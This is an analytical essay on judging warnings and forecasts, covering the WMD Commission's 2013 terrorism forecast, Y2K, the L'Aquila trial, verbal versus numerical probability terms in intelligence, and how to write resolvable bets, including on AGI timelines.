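When a predicted harm does not come, the people who warned of it can say that it was prevented because somebody listened, an excuse most other forecasters lack. Sometimes this is true, but people whose warnings were baseless can say it too.

The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, created by the US Congress and led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, published *World at Risk* in December 2008. The executive summary begins with a forecast that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013 "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". The commissioners thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one, and decided not to cover chemical and radiological weapons.

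The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that in over 100 pages the commissioners never explained how they had arrived at "more likely than not", beyond saying that they had talked to a lot of experts. It also pointed out that one commissioner, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, had been making similar forecasts about nuclear terrorism since 1995 and kept moving the end date.

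Another commissioner, Henry Sokolski, signed the report but called it "imbalanced" in his *Additional View of Commissioner Henry Sokolski*, because he considered the spread of nuclear weapons to new states the main danger. A month later, according to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, he criticised the forecast itself for depending on a government estimate under which the attack might be a single letter bomb that killed one or several people. Graham answered worries about scale by saying that the anthrax letters of 2001 had killed only five people but had cost the government and the economy billions of dollars. That is a fair point about harm, but few readers would have taken "weapon of mass destruction" to mean a letter.

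In a January 2010 report card, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) gave four reasons for its forecast. Terrorists were trying to get these weapons, the weapons suited their tactics, their networks had global reach, and the materials and know-how were spreading. These are reasons to think the risk was rising, but they don't give a probability or a date. Talent acknowledged in PBS's *'F' for Obama Administration's Biological Attack Readiness* that the commission had no intelligence pointing to an attack in 2013, only trend lines.

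The five years covered by the forecast ended in December 2013 without a biological or nuclear attack by terrorists. Mauroni (2014), in *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism*, counted only anthrax hoaxes and a few failed attempts to use ricin, a plant poison. Mauroni, who directed the US Air Force's centre for countering weapons of mass destruction, set aside the FBI's much wider definition of the term. American criminal law treats an ordinary bomb as a weapon of mass destruction, and in April 2013 prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using one. The forecast came true under that definition, but the same forecast would come true for almost any five-year period.

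Susan Brooks, who chaired a congressional hearing in February 2014, counted the warning as a success for a different reason. In the transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Bioterrorism* (2014), she says that the attack in Syria was "just that sort of an attack". But the Syrian attack used sarin, a chemical weapon, and the American government had blamed the Syrian army for it, not terrorists.

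### What "unless" does

The commission would have been right if terrorists had attacked. If they didn't, its forecast could be wrong only if the world had failed to act decisively, because otherwise the forecast would not have applied. The commissioners never defined decisive action, so a defender can always say that the world did enough. Clifford's forecast about AI had the same problem if it depended on regulation.

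The commissioners' later statements make that defence difficult. The report card gave the government an F for its ability to respond to a biological attack and recorded that the risk had continued to grow. Graham told PBS that the odds had "probably gone up", without repeating the "unless" condition. He omitted it again the next month, when Flanigan (2010) quoted him as giving "better than a fifty-fifty chance". In April 2015, Talent testified that he feared preparedness had declined in most areas since 2011 (Talent 2015, *Testimony of former Senator Jim Talent*). If he was right, the world did not act decisively, which means the forecast applied and was wrong.

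A defender could answer that this F was for America's ability to cope after an attack, which would hardly prevent one in Pakistan. Meanwhile, the United States had killed or captured much of al-Qaeda's leadership. Mauroni said this campaign might have led terrorists to scale back their plans for such weapons, but they might also never have been very interested or capable. Kadlec (2014), a former White House adviser on biological defence, told the February hearing that the absence of an attack "may be more a matter of luck" and of American efforts. The absence of an attack is not enough to show which of these explanations is right.

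The miss doesn't count for much anyway. If "more likely than not" means 51%, the Brier penalty is 0.26 for being wrong and 0.24 for being right. Talent's 2015 testimony is more revealing. He restated the threat at length without mentioning the 2013 date, and said the commission had found that terrorists "may well be successful", which is weaker than what it had said.

Allison was more candid in an article in PRISM's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2018), where he said he had bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that terrorists would set off a nuclear bomb somewhere by the end of 2014. He was happy to lose, but stood by his odds. He argued that if a coin is weighted to land heads 51% of the time, a single tail shows very little. He then put the odds at 51% or higher for the decade ending in 2024, and again there was no attack.

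Allison is right about a single toss, but showing that his estimate was wrong would take less than the lifetime of quiet decades he claimed. Suppose someone thought Allison's 51% per decade and a sceptic's 1% were equally likely to be right. After one quiet decade they should put a 33% chance on Allison's figure, and after two about 20%.

The article's title asks whether we beat the odds or changed them. Allison lists nine developments that reduced the danger and nine that increased it. Since he gave the second decade the same odds as the first, his answer must be that we were mostly lucky.

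### Why it can be right to warn at 2%

A warning can be worth giving even if the harm is unlikely. Suppose a precaution costs 1, the disaster would cost 100, and the precaution would avert half of that loss. Taking it saves 50 if the disaster strikes and nothing if it doesn't. The expected saving is therefore 50 times the probability of the disaster, which exceeds the cost when that probability is above 2%. In general, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of the disaster, times the loss, times the share of the loss averted, exceeds the cost of the precaution.

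Suppose each precaution costs 1 unit and saves 50 if the harm would otherwise have occurred. If a perfectly calibrated adviser warns when the chance of harm is 2%, no harm will follow 98 of every 100 warnings on average, and the precautions will only break even. At 4%, 100 precautions cost 100 units and save 200, though 96 of the warnings will look like false alarms.

People in the road-salt experiments followed advice less after too many false alarms. The formula can include this effect. If distrust means that the precaution averts only 40% of the harm, the threshold rises from 2% to 2.5%.

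By the same arithmetic, Graham and Talent didn't need their forecast to justify spending on medicines. Their report card estimated that developing the missing vaccines and drugs would cost $3.4 billion a year for five years, or $17 billion. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Strategic Perspectives of the Bioterrorism Threat* (2015), the subcommittee's next chair, Martha McSally, said that a biological attack could do over $1 trillion of economic damage. If the medicines prevented half of that damage, they would be worth buying as long as the chance of an attack during the years they remained usable was above 3.4%.

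But the 3.4% has to be the chance of a trillion-dollar attack on the United States. The commission's forecast covered any attack, anywhere, perhaps with a single letter, and a 51% chance of that is very little guide to the chance of a catastrophe. The commissioners made the two harder to tell apart in January 2010, when they wrote that the likely attack would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological Threats* (2010) summarised this as a claim that such an attack was highly likely. McSally called a biological attack a "low-probability but high-consequence event", which is a better argument for buying vaccines because it can still hold after many years without an attack.

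Allison came close to conceding this when he wrote that, on a subject he felt so strongly about, he might have "slipped from analysis to advocacy", and that it didn't much matter whether the odds were 51% or 15%. The difference matters for his credibility, though, and he could have given the lower figure if it was enough to justify action.

The formula is also easy to abuse. If the loss is a million times the cost, and action averts half of it, the threshold for acting is a probability of two in a million. No track record could show whether a risk that an adviser puts at two in a million is really two in a billion, so a warning of that kind has to be judged on its argument.

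### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also become wrong because people act on it. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a blackout if nobody repairs the grid, and every ten points in the published forecast prompt repairs that lower the true chance by six points. If the forecaster publishes 40%, the true chance drops to 16%, and the forecast is far too high. Only a published forecast of 25% would remain accurate, because the repairs it prompts would lower the true chance by 15 points, from 40% to 25%.

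Herbert Simon proved in 1954 that there is always a forecast that still matches the risk after people respond to it, provided their response changes smoothly with the forecast. If their response changes abruptly, there may be no such forecast. For example, suppose a grid's owners do nothing when the forecast chance of failure is below 30% and repair everything when it is 30% or above. A forecast of 20% then leaves the chance at 40%, and a forecast of 40% brings it close to zero.

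In the smooth case, a forecaster who publishes 25% stays calibrated, but the public faces a 25% risk instead of the 16% it would face if the forecaster published 40%. Scoring warnings as ordinary forecasts therefore rewards forecasters for being less useful. But presenting 40% as the chance of harm after repairs would be a false forecast. The honest solution is to publish the 40% as the chance of harm if nobody acts.

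### The year 2000 problem

Many twentieth-century programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned that payrolls, banks, power stations and much else could fail. By the usual estimates, governments and companies spent a few hundred billion dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many people concluded that the problem had been a hoax, and many programmers were annoyed at getting no credit for preventing the failures.

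There is good evidence that the millennium bug was real. A few days before the new year, thousands of card readers in British shops began rejecting cards because they checked dates several days ahead and couldn't handle 2000. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for months afterwards, and gave more than 150 of them a wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Programmers had also found many faults by setting the clocks forward on test machines. At least some of the systems they repaired would very likely have failed otherwise.

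The repairs may not have prevented a catastrophe. Italy, Russia and South Korea had done much less than the United States and Britain, and the State Department was worried enough to let embassy staff leave Russia and three of its neighbours. None of these countries had serious failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the money had therefore been wasted, and that for most systems it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke.

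The comparison isn't quite fair, because countries that started late often relied less on old computers, and they bought software that American companies had already repaired and could copy other people's fixes. But these advantages would have had to be very large to reduce a collapse to almost nothing. Most likely, repairs prevented many expensive local failures, particularly in banks and government offices, and the predictions of general collapse were wrong.

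The Y2K repairs don't excuse everyone who predicted disaster. Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, put the chance of a severe global recession at 70% when the repairs were well under way and in the news. He was forecasting what would happen, not what would happen if nobody acted, so his estimate should already have allowed for the repairs. The world economy grew strongly in 2000, and his Brier penalty was 0.49 (0.7 squared).

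### Reassurance at L'Aquila

Officials can also make the opposite mistake of giving too much reassurance. By March 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months, and a local technician was alarming people with predictions based on radon gas. On 31 March the government's advisory commission on major risks met there. One seismologist said a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but nobody could rule it out. But before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection agency, had told a television reporter that the scientists saw no danger because the small shocks were releasing energy. He also agreed when the reporter suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine.

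Six days later an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people. Relatives said some victims would normally have gone outdoors after the tremors that night, but stayed inside because of what officials had told them.

In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had asked for. Many scientists abroad protested that the court was punishing people for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. The prosecutors had argued that the defendants assessed the risk carelessly and reassured people without good reason. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

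The appeal court's distinction seems right. "Unlikely" was a sound forecast, since even during such a series of small shocks the chance of a large earthquake on any given day is well below 1%. The claim about energy was false, because small shocks make a large one slightly more likely. It also obscured that different precautions make sense at different levels of risk. Evacuating a city for weeks probably wasn't worth the expense, as the seismologist Thomas van Stiphout and two colleagues calculated in 2010. Sleeping in the car for a night is a minor inconvenience, and for someone in an old stone house it could make sense at a chance of one in a thousand. Residents needed to know the chance of a large earthquake, or at least not be falsely reassured, to decide for themselves.

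Advisers who can go to prison for reassuring people, but face no penalty for a false alarm, have a strong reason to warn about everything. Three months after the convictions, the Italian authorities issued an earthquake alert in Garfagnana, Tuscany, and thousands of people spent a winter night outdoors. No large earthquake followed. We can't conclude from this one case that the trial caused the alert, or that issuing it was a mistake.

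### Ways to test a warning

Graham and Talent could have given two forecasts, say 60% if governments adopted none of their 13 recommendations and 30% if they adopted all of them. Congress could then have seen how much they expected the recommendations to reduce the risk. *World at Risk* has no such estimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends such conditional questions for AI, because an official who sees only a 20% chance of some event can't tell whether a particular policy would change that chance.

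A serious weakness of paired forecasts is that only one of the two can be tested. If an adviser exaggerates the danger of doing nothing and the government acts, nobody can score the exaggeration. Governments act on some warnings and ignore others, so someone who makes many such pairs will eventually have results of both kinds. But governments probably act on the more convincing warnings, so the ones they ignore aren't a fair sample. They also usually adopt only some of the recommendations, a case neither forecast covers.

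A warning can also be tested early if the disaster has to develop through visible stages. The commission said al-Qaeda would be able to make and use biological weapons if it recruited skilled bioscientists. The commissioners could have listed what they expected to see by 2010 or 2011 if they were right, such as trained microbiologists joining the group or police finding a working device for spraying anthrax. The abortive ricin attempts that Mauroni counted suggest that terrorists were far less advanced than the forecast required. For AI, the RAND researchers suggest watching for systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or that automate more than half of AI research. If either happens, they suggest revising any forecast of slow progress.

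This fails when the stages are secret or when people explain the signs away, as the CIA's analysts did with the Soviet calcium. It also fails when nobody has decided beforehand how much each sign should count. Allison, for example, considered eighteen developments, and his view did not change. Some signs also measure activity rather than safety. The government earned one of its A grades by completing a review of laboratory security, although the commissioners said that reviews alone would not protect anyone.

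The remaining method is to look at places that ignored the warning, as Quiggin did. When it works, it is the most persuasive of the three, because people can see what happened without the precaution instead of having to imagine it. But places that ignore a warning may have had less to fear, and they may benefit from other people's precautions, as Italy did from American software repairs. The method can't test a warning about a harm that would reach every country at once, and it helps little with a forecast like Graham and Talent's, which a single attack anywhere would have fulfilled.

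## Do explicit probabilities improve advice and public understanding?

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, as he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

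No attack came. Under the Brier rule, the member who meant 20% would receive a penalty of 0.04 and the member who meant 80% would receive 0.64, although both had approved the same sentence.

In 1961 a vague phrase may have contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion. President Kennedy had asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, to assess a plan to land Cuban exiles there and overthrow Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. Castro's forces defeated the landing within three days.

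Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he hadn't insisted on figures. It is unclear whether 30% would have stopped Kennedy. A chronology kept by the A-Mark Foundation quotes the chiefs' wording more fully, including their view that the landing "could contribute to the eventual overthrow of the Castro regime" even if it fell short. If Kennedy believed that, he might have gone ahead at 30%, but he would have known the risk he was accepting.

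### From Kent's chart to the official scales

Kent described the Yugoslav episode in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, and proposed a remedy. He and a colleague, Max Foster, first assigned odds to eleven phrases, then saw that their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. They settled on five phrases: "almost certain" (93% ± 6), "probable" (75% ± 12), "chances about even" (50% ± 10), "probably not" (30% ± 10) and "almost certainly not" (7% ± 5). They reserved "possible" for important events to which nobody could give odds, and writers were never to strengthen it with a word like "serious".

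Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, thought this gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. Even Kent struggled to be consistent. He treated "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which is 30% on the chart, but the note beneath the chart puts it at about one in four. He also noticed that analysts used "could" both for what a country was able to do and for what might happen. The same ambiguity makes Matt Clifford's remark about AI hard to judge.

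The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, according to an article published by the CIA. Today, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires American analysts to use a fixed set of words for likelihood. The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) explains Britain's own list.

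| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
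| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

An event with a 42% chance is therefore "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British scale has no term for exactly 50%. Both scales are also crude for low probabilities, where the most serious warnings tend to fall. The British term "remote chance" covers both a 4% risk and a risk of one in ten thousand, though a costly precaution could easily make sense against the first and not the second.

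Both governments distinguish probability from confidence, which is how solid the basis for the estimate is. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. American analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, but they sometimes give only the confidence level. Friedman and colleagues cite the 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the presidential election, which included a scale of likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgments. Two agencies had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and a third had "moderate confidence", so readers had to guess how probable each agency thought this was.

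### Do the numbers mean anything?

If analysts can't judge the odds, asking them for numbers will only make their guesses look scientific. The best evidence that they can comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts working on the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a probability, such as a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Experts from outside the analysts' division judged the outcomes.

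The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, better than the 0.240 they would have got by always forecasting the events' overall frequency. They were also underconfident. If their managers had changed every 75% to 90% and every 90% to certainty, with matching changes below 50%, the typical gap between probability and frequency would have fallen from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. But Mandel and Barnes derived this correction from the same forecasts they tested it on, and they warn other agencies not to copy it. Replacing 90% with certainty is also reckless under the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty when a forecast made with certainty is wrong.

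Mandel and Barnes's main result excludes about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous. It also excludes the 16% of forecasts that had no number because the analysts had used words like "could" or "might". When Mandel and Barnes counted the forecasts without numbers as 50% forecasts, the score worsened only to 0.097, so leaving them out doesn't explain the good result.

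Words can give a similar record if they have fixed meanings. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up study, translated terms such as "likely" into numbers and again found good calibration, good discrimination and some underconfidence. However, it could translate only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts.

Friedman and colleagues estimated how much accuracy forecasts lose when words replace percentages. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made in tournaments between 2011 and 2015, on questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They replaced each percentage with the midpoint of a broader category and scored the forecasts again. The table shows how much worse the average Brier score became.

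| Rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven American bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Three levels, like low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two categories, like "we judge" and "we doubt" | 31.4% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their penalties were very small to begin with. Across all forecasters, using the American scale worsened a score of 0.153 by only about 0.001. This supports a fixed scale more than it supports exact percentages. Rounding to seven equal bands slightly improved the typical result for ordinary forecasters' most extreme forecasts, presumably because it made them less overconfident.

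But the calculation assumes that readers know the scale and take each word to mean the middle of its band. Kennedy would have had to know that "fair" meant 30%. The real loss depends on how far readers' guesses are from what the writer meant, and the tournament data can't measure that.

The forecasts also looked only 76 days ahead on average. People who can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance over eleven weeks may not be able to do so when forecasting what AI will do in 2035. Over short periods, though, the ability seems fairly common. Education, numeracy and style of thinking made little difference to how finely people could usefully divide the probability scale. An hour's training in probability helped, so the analysts Kent called poets could probably have learned to do it.

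Ordinary reports contain no numerical probabilities, so their accuracy is harder to measure. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, took 99 forecasts from 41 American intelligence reports and put the same questions to an internal market where intelligence staff traded on the outcomes. Five experienced analysts then read the reports and estimated the probability each writer had meant. The market's forecasts were more accurate than these estimates.

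Mandel objected in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (2019) that the five analysts may have read their own opinions into the reports. They had stated their own forecasts before estimating what the reports meant, and the two sets of numbers were strongly correlated. Their own forecasts were also about as accurate as the market's. The objection is convincing, but it shows only that nobody can tell how good the reports were, because the writers didn't say what odds they had in mind.

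### Ninety per cent sure and often wrong

Officials did worse in a much larger study. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty countries, all attending Canadian, Norwegian, US or NATO defence colleges. They made 63,130 judgements about how likely various statements were to be true. Statements they rated 90% likely to be true were true 58% of the time, and 96% of the participants would have scored better if they had been less certain about every statement.

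On the statements to which the officials gave a 90% chance, their Brier score was about 0.35, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. They were especially prone to believing false statements. The bias was much the same for present facts and future events, and whether they expressed their judgments in words or numbers, so asking officials to avoid percentages wouldn't remove it.

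In an experiment within the study, two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. Any ministry could try training this short, although a better survey result doesn't prove that officials will be more careful in a crisis a year later.

The Canadian analysts were underconfident and these officials were badly overconfident, but the two groups worked differently. The analysts wrote about regions they knew, consulted colleagues and had to defend each forecast to a manager, while the officials answered a survey from intuition. An adviser answering a television interviewer's question is in a position closer to that of the officials, so listeners should probably be suspicious of an off-the-cuff 90%. Careful procedures don't guarantee accuracy, though. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons in formal American estimates. The judgements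 were quite overconfident at first and improved over time.

### What audiences make of "likely"

Kent's essay appeared beside Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey of how intelligence analysts and policy staff understood such terms. Wark found that they generally agreed about "probable" and a few equivalents but disagreed a great deal about other expressions. People also give the same word different numbers in different settings, and so do weather forecasters, even though they learn official definitions. Most speakers still prefer words to numbers because words feel more natural.

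Publishing a table of definitions does little to help people interpret probability terms. In an online experiment, researchers gave 924 people statements that used the American terms and asked what probabilities they meant. Without any guide, 32% of the answers matched the official ranges. A table in a separate window, or a note that appeared when people moved the mouse over the term, made little difference. Only putting the range next to the term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", helped substantially, raising the share of matching answers to 66%.

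This is a problem for Britain's practice of explaining the terms in a separate scale. Regular readers of intelligence may learn the scale, but the public probably won't. Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, has used the same terms in its Twitter updates on the war in Ukraine and published a guide to them. Someone who sees "realistic possibility" in one post has little reason to look for the guide, or to suspect that the phrase means slightly less than an even chance.

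Officials sometimes worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants saw a figure on a subject such as unemployment, either by itself, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. The figures were about the present, so the experiments don't show how people react to a forecast or to its failure. When a forecast fails, an expert who expressed the uncertainty as a number can lose less trust than one who expressed it in words.

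Numbers also affect decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, gave national security professionals hypothetical choices. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky action and more interested in gathering further information, although critics had feared that numbers would make decision-makers reckless. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers worsened their overconfidence, especially among the least accurate. The much larger 2025 study found similar biases with words and numbers, so this drawback may be smaller than it first looked, but it is still a reason to train advisers before asking them for percentages.

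### What the critics get right

The British government says it uses words because a figure like 55% would seem too precise for judgements that mostly don't rest on quantitative data. This is a reasonable objection to 55%, but not to "about even" followed by a range in brackets. People also don't have to use odd-looking figures, and about three-quarters of the tournament forecasts were multiples of five.

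A more serious objection is that some probabilities have no basis. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of such matters as how soon a new invention would become obsolete. "We simply do not know," he wrote. In the tournaments, forecasters without a statistical model still did much better than chance, which answers Keynes for events a few months away but not for the events twenty years away that he was writing about. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by RAND, says that the field lacks the settled forecasts needed to check calibration. A forecast of a 30% chance of AGI by 2035 therefore tells us what the forecaster believes, which is useful for finding disagreements like the one on Kent's board, but it shouldn't be trusted as much as a forecast of a 30% chance of rain.

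Kent wanted the forecaster to say only "possible", as a signal to make contingency plans. He admitted that the signal fails if the reader has already seen too many trivial possibilities. His superiors also disliked being told that something was impossible to estimate. They would ask what the analysts were paid for, or threaten to get the figures from people who knew less.

People can quote a number without its conditions. Kent's office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign country might divide nuclear material it didn't yet have among weapons nobody had built. In case someone separated the tables from the text, the office printed a warning across them in red against using them without the accompanying cautions. Leaving out probabilities doesn't prevent distortion either, as Clifford discovered when headline writers rearranged a forecast that had none. It is safer to put the condition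 and the number in the same short sentence. A newspaper can still quote only part of it, but a journalist who quotes one is more likely to quote both.

Vagueness also protects the speaker from blame. Kent thought analysts were often looking for an expression that "absolves us completely of the responsibility", and under current American rules they should not avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. Yet Friedman writes that American agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on their accuracy, on the grounds that it could expose analysts to excessive criticism. They have some reason to worry, since people do blame forecasters for single misses.

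The Canadian division compromised by having its analysts put the numbers in internal versions of their reports and leave them out of the finished ones. Managers could then check the analysts' accuracy without giving anyone a percentage to quote against them. But the ministers and officials who read the finished reports had to judge for themselves what probability the words meant, as Kennedy did.

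### Planning without a date

RAND's researchers recommend using AGI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than optimising plans around a point estimate. They compare AGI to a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, which governments prepare for even if they think it unlikely. They argue that planners should concentrate on plausible, serious and difficult futures, particularly those nobody has prepared for, instead of debating exact probabilities.

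This is sensible advice for someone whose experts disagree by decades, and it guards against planning only for the most comfortable future. But calling a future "plausible" is itself a vague judgement about its probability. A planner who prepares for AGI by 2030 but not for an alien invasion has implicitly estimated the probability of both. Friedman and colleagues point out that nobody can logically support a high-stakes decision without believing that success is likely enough to make it worthwhile.

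Suppose a ministry can afford only one of two plans, which cost the same. The first would save £10 billion only if AGI arrives by 2030, and the second would save £4 billion only if it doesn't. The first has higher expected savings only if the chance of AGI by 2030 is above 4/14, or about 29%. A minister who chooses it on that basis is assuming the chance is above 29%, even if nobody has stated a probability.

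The ministry doesn't need to know whether the chance is 45% or 60%, because the first plan is better in both cases. If its advisers' estimates run from 10% to 60%, the choice depends on who is right, and the ministry should find out why they disagree or look for a plan that works reasonably well either way. Some decisions hardly depend on the date. For example, RAND's researchers think governments should keep investing in innovation whatever they believe about AGI, and can adjust their policies on jobs as the effects appear.

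## Can forecasts about AI risk be given workable resolution criteria?

A probability helps people judge a forecaster only if they can agree afterwards on whether the event happened. The British astronomer Martin Rees took more care over this than most. In the early 2000s he predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. The casualties had to occur within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. The figures would come from the World Health Organization and two national health agencies, and the highest would count. In 2017 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side, with $400 for charity at stake.

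Covid easily passed the threshold, with about 1.4 million confirmed deaths in the second half of 2020 alone. But Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, and nobody knew whether covid was one. Rees and Pinker write in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021) that most experts in January 2021 thought the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. But they agreed by email that they couldn't dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so they put off settling the bet.

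"Bioerror" was also vague about what kind of accident counted. It could be read to include a laboratory worker catching the virus from a bat while collecting samples in a cave. In June 2021 the organisers of a forecasting site had to rule on such a case a day after opening the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Did COVID-19 originate in a lab in Wuhan, China?* (2021). They decided that the laboratory didn't need to have created the virus, but that an employee infected by an animal in the field would not count.

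Rees and Pinker agreed on a rule in 2022. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men who thinks the virus came from a laboratory, Rees would win if at least two public health agencies from a list of 11 said by the end of 2024 that a lab leak was more likely than not. Fewer than two did, and Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), a question with matching terms, resolved as "No". Pinker therefore won, four years late. It isn't clear whether Long Bets has issued its own ruling.

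By then both men thought a laboratory origin was the more likely explanation. Rees told Ridley so, and Pinker put the chance at 0.6. In *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, Pinker (2024) called the original bet "too-vague-to-settle" and accepted that winning it would not resolve the scientific question.

The choice of judges probably decided the result. Ridley expected the agencies to say nothing, mostly out of bureaucratic inertia, and one of the 11, Public Health England, no longer existed. The FBI and the US Department of Energy had said by 2023 that they leaned towards a laboratory origin, and the CIA joined them in January 2025, about three weeks after the deadline, but none of the three is a public health agency. The scientific argument continues. Weissman (2026) calculates in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* that the odds strongly favour an origin in research.

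### Better wording and its price

Rees and Pinker could have bet on whether any new disease, whatever its cause, would kill a million people. Rees would have won without dispute, but Pinker says he would never have taken that bet, and its outcome would have been no evidence about the dangers of biotechnology.

They could also have named the judges at the start, as the sceptic Michael Shermer and the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb did in a newer Long Bets wager for $1,000. According to Particle.news' *Avi Loeb Accepts Michael Shermer's $1,000 Long Bets Challenge on Alien Confirmation*, Loeb wins if at least two of NASA, the National Science Foundation and the American Astronomical Society affirm a discovery of alien intelligence or alien life by the end of 2030. The bet should end on time, but only because Shermer wins if fewer than two do so. Precise terms can also become less precise when other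 people report them. International Business Times UK's *Sceptic Michael Shermer Reportedly Bets That 'Extraterrestrials Will Not Be Confirmed'* (2026) mentions only extraterrestrial intelligence, so its readers would think a microbe from Mars didn't count.

Another option was to cancel the bet if nobody had established the cause by some later date. That is fair to both sides, but a government could then cancel the bet by hiding evidence of an accident. A panel could also have estimated the probability of a laboratory origin and divided the money accordingly. If the panel had agreed with Pinker's estimate of 0.6, 60% would have gone to Rees's charity. The division would then have depended on the panel's opinion, which might be wrong.

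A resolution criterion can name a judge and still fail if its verb is vague. Metaculus' *Will any body of the US federal government conclude that COVID-19 originated* (2021) asked whether any US federal body would "conclude" that covid came from a laboratory in Hubei, the province that contains Wuhan. It resolved as "Ambiguous" in December 2021. By then one intelligence agency had judged a laboratory accident most likely, with moderate confidence, and presumably nobody could say whether that counted as a conclusion.

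### How definitions move the date of AGI

Forecasts about AI have an extra difficulty because people don't agree on what they are predicting. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Grace and colleagues defined the earlier milestone as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They defined full automation as the point when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. For both, they told respondents to consider what was feasible, not what businesses would adopt, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

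Grace and colleagues don't know why the two dates are so far apart, but the questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may make automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have ignored the instructions and predicted when employers would actually replace people.

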